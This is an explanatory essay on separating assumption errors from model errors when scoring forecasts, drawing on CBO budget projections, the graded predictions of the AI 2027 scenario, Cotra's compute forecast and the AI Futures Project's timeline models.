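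The share of the revision attributed to each cause depends on when it is calculated. The Congressional Research Service's *Baseline Budget Projections* (2005) examined the same ten years after only three had passed, and attributed about 60 per cent of the revision to policy, a third to technical factors and less than a tenth to the economy. By 2011 the share due to legislation was 72 per cent.

The boundaries between categories can also mislead. The CBO first estimated that the 2008 bank rescue would cost $189 billion and later reduced this to $19 billion. It left the original $189 billion in the legislative category and counted the correction as technical. The CBO calls the whole table "only a very rough approximation", because for most laws nobody can measure the actual effect on the budget.

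Tariffs caused a larger problem in 2025, because the president raised them without a new law. The CBO had projected $76 billion in customs duties for the year, and the government collected $195 billion (CBO 2026). The deficit was $101 billion smaller than the CBO projected in January 2025, but $13 billion larger than projected when customs duties are excluded. The CBO doesn't try to predict decisions like the president's, but by convention it still counts their effects as its own errors, so it published the results both ways.

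The same convention affects longer projections. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *National Debt Outlook Gets Worse as Interest Costs Exceed $1 Trillion Annually* reports that technical changes lowered the projected ten-year deficit by $2.7 trillion in February 2026, mostly because of the new tariffs. A reader who took "technical" to mean "caused by the model" would think the CBO's methods had failed badly. Trade policy then changed again, and the CBO's *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy* reports that changes through the end of July add $0.9 trillion to deficits over the following decade.

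If an AI forecaster sorted errors into "regulation", "compute" and "other", a voluntary pause by companies would end up in "other" and look like a fault in the model. It is safer to separate what the forecaster tried to predict from what they held fixed or excluded, regardless of who makes the decision.

### What the grading of *AI 2027* measures

*AI 2027* contains enough dated numbers for its authors to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In July they added that newer data pointed to about 75 per cent.

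Each prediction received a multiplier, with 1 meaning that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 meaning that it was half as fast. The multipliers were then combined.

| Subject | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | Rises from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
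| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Compute | | Mostly on pace |
| How much AI speeds up research | | Behind |

The result depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the multipliers. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, so a plain average would mostly measure data centre construction. They averaged within each category first, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent depending on the method. A plain average would have given 75 per cent, and the median of the 15 predictions was 84 per cent.

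Both methods mix inputs with results. Compute is an input, and the benchmark scores partly measure what researchers achieved with it. If compute was on pace but capabilities were behind, the scenario probably made a model error by overestimating what a given amount of compute would achieve. If the companies trained on less compute than the scenario assumed, some of the shortfall is an assumption error. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess is that no company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, which was released in February 2025, but they are extremely unsure. They didn't rerun the scenario with the actual compute, so the 65 per cent doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from each cause.

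A third cause of the shortfall is a wrong starting point. Lifland and Kokotajlo now think AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had believed, so their estimate for the end of that year is about the same as their original estimate for its beginning. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a critic objected that, by the group's own estimate, this speed-up was only 17 per cent of what the scenario predicted, and that the 65 per cent mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. Someone who appears to be one of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research.

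The result for time horizons depends on which line counts as the forecast. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, counting only runs that matched the scenario's speed, which makes the forecast almost exactly right. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the group's published graph, because that graph contained an error, so a forecast read from the graph was far too fast.

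The multiplier also omits unquantified assumptions. In the scenario, the leading company's rivals are three to nine months behind. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the real lead among the top American companies is at most two months. A closer race might push companies to take more risks or make it harder for any one company to pause, but nobody has worked out how the scenario would change.

Lifland and Kokotajlo obtained new dates by stretching the scenario's timeline. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it would start about four months earlier. They also expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, and when they allowed for this in their own model, the period ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. This was the same technique as scoring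 with actual inputs, applied to the future.

An older forecast separates more clearly into assumptions that held and assumptions that did not. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would transform the world by comparing the compute it might need with the compute people could afford. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, who checked her inputs one by one. She was close on how much companies would spend and how many calculations a dollar would buy. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, and the actual rate was about 200 per cent. Over five years, algorithms would improve 3.7-fold at her rate and 243-fold at the actual one. Cotra had taken her rate mainly from a single study of an easy task and had said that she was least certain about this input, so anyone updating her forecast would know to replace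 it first.

### The acceleration that the model missed

Some misses can't be explained by a failed assumption. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its modelling and evidence had noticeably improved and that it felt somewhat more confident in its forecasts. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even under the most aggressive version of their August model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, the chance of this had been less than 4 per cent. The forecasts were conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development, but a slowdown can't explain this miss because progress was faster than forecast. The error must therefore lie in the inputs, the model or the measurement.

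The measurement could account for much of it, because Lifland and colleagues derived the 1.7 from METR's estimates rather than observing it directly. METR wouldn't be surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and the same calculation converts those figures to 1.2 and 2.6. At the low end, there might be nothing for the August model to explain.

If the 1.7 is right, it should lower confidence in the August model but not eliminate it. Suppose a reader was 90 per cent sure of the August model and thought a rival model would have given the acceleration a 30 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, the reader should now be about 55 per cent sure of the August model and 45 per cent sure of the rival.

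Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in the model's settings and in its structure. The first possible fault they list concerns coding by AI that is close to an Automated Coder. They call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions, which is reasonable given that it came five days after METR published its study.

Meanwhile they kept the model and discarded every run that didn't match the speed-up of 1.7, as Howerton and colleagues discarded weeks that didn't match the pandemic. This can identify better settings, but it can't reveal a fault in the model's structure, because every remaining run shares it. In the typical remaining run, AI in September 2026 already matched the median researcher's judgement about which ideas are worth trying, which someone could test. If AI didn't match it, those runs reach the right speed-up for the wrong reason, and the February 2027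 date they give for a Superhuman AI Researcher loses much of its support.

### What to save on the day of publication

Nobody can split an error later without a record of what the forecaster assumed. The record for the forecast of two doublings in 14 months might look like this:

| What to save | Example |
|---|---|
| The model | Code, version and settings. In short: if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon |
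| The input path | Training compute grows fourfold a year for all 14 months. Source for the actual figure: Epoch AI |
| The conditions | No decision or war stops training at every leading company for more than three months |
| How to judge whether each condition failed | Company statements or reports by two major news agencies. A named outsider decides within a month of the deadline |

A forecast must be scored with the version of the model that produced the published result. The faulty graph for *AI 2027* shows how easily a model and a published result can differ. The AI Futures Project now links its updates to dated versions of its forecasts, and its April 2026 update listed the reasons for each change. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years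 to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings.

With both versions saved, a reader can estimate how much each change moved the date, but the estimates depend on which change is applied first. With a constant doubling time of 5.5 months, the lower requirement brings the date forward by almost nine months, but with a constant doubling time of four months, it does so by only about six. Anyone who divides the error between the two changes should therefore state the order used or give the results for both orders.

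The input path needs a cutoff date for each assumption, because the dates may differ. For its February outlook, the CBO (2026) used trade policy as of 20 November 2025, economic developments as of 3 December and laws as of 14 January 2026. Readers can therefore tell that the projection doesn't include a tariff change made in December. Someone forecasting AI risk could likewise date their assumptions about export controls and companies' spending plans.

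Each condition also needs a source of data. Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to check assumptions about restrictions, and AI companies may never disclose how much compute they used. When the exact value is unknown, the scorer can run the model with a range. If outsiders know only that compute grew between twofold and fourfold a year, the new run gives between one and two doublings. An outcome of 1.4 doublings could then mean that the model was 0.4 too low or 0.6 too high, so the scorer should leave undecided how much of the error came from the model and how much from the assumptions.

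Forecasters who rely on judgement have no model to rerun, but they can write down in advance what they would forecast with different inputs. The form's line on the effect of reversal records this for the main assumptions. Someone who waits until compute has slowed to say "I would have expected one doubling" may be remembering honestly, but may also be influenced by knowing that the answer was 1.4. For the same reason, when there is a model, an outsider should rerun it where possible, using the saved settings without adjusting them to fit the outcome.

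The record should also state when the forecaster will withdraw the forecast instead of correcting it. A model fitted to years of rapid growth is probably still useful if compute grows half as fast, but it is of little use if governments ban large training runs. The forecaster might write, "If training compute stops growing for more than six months, we will not score this forecast. We will instead score the 5 per cent probability we gave to a ban."
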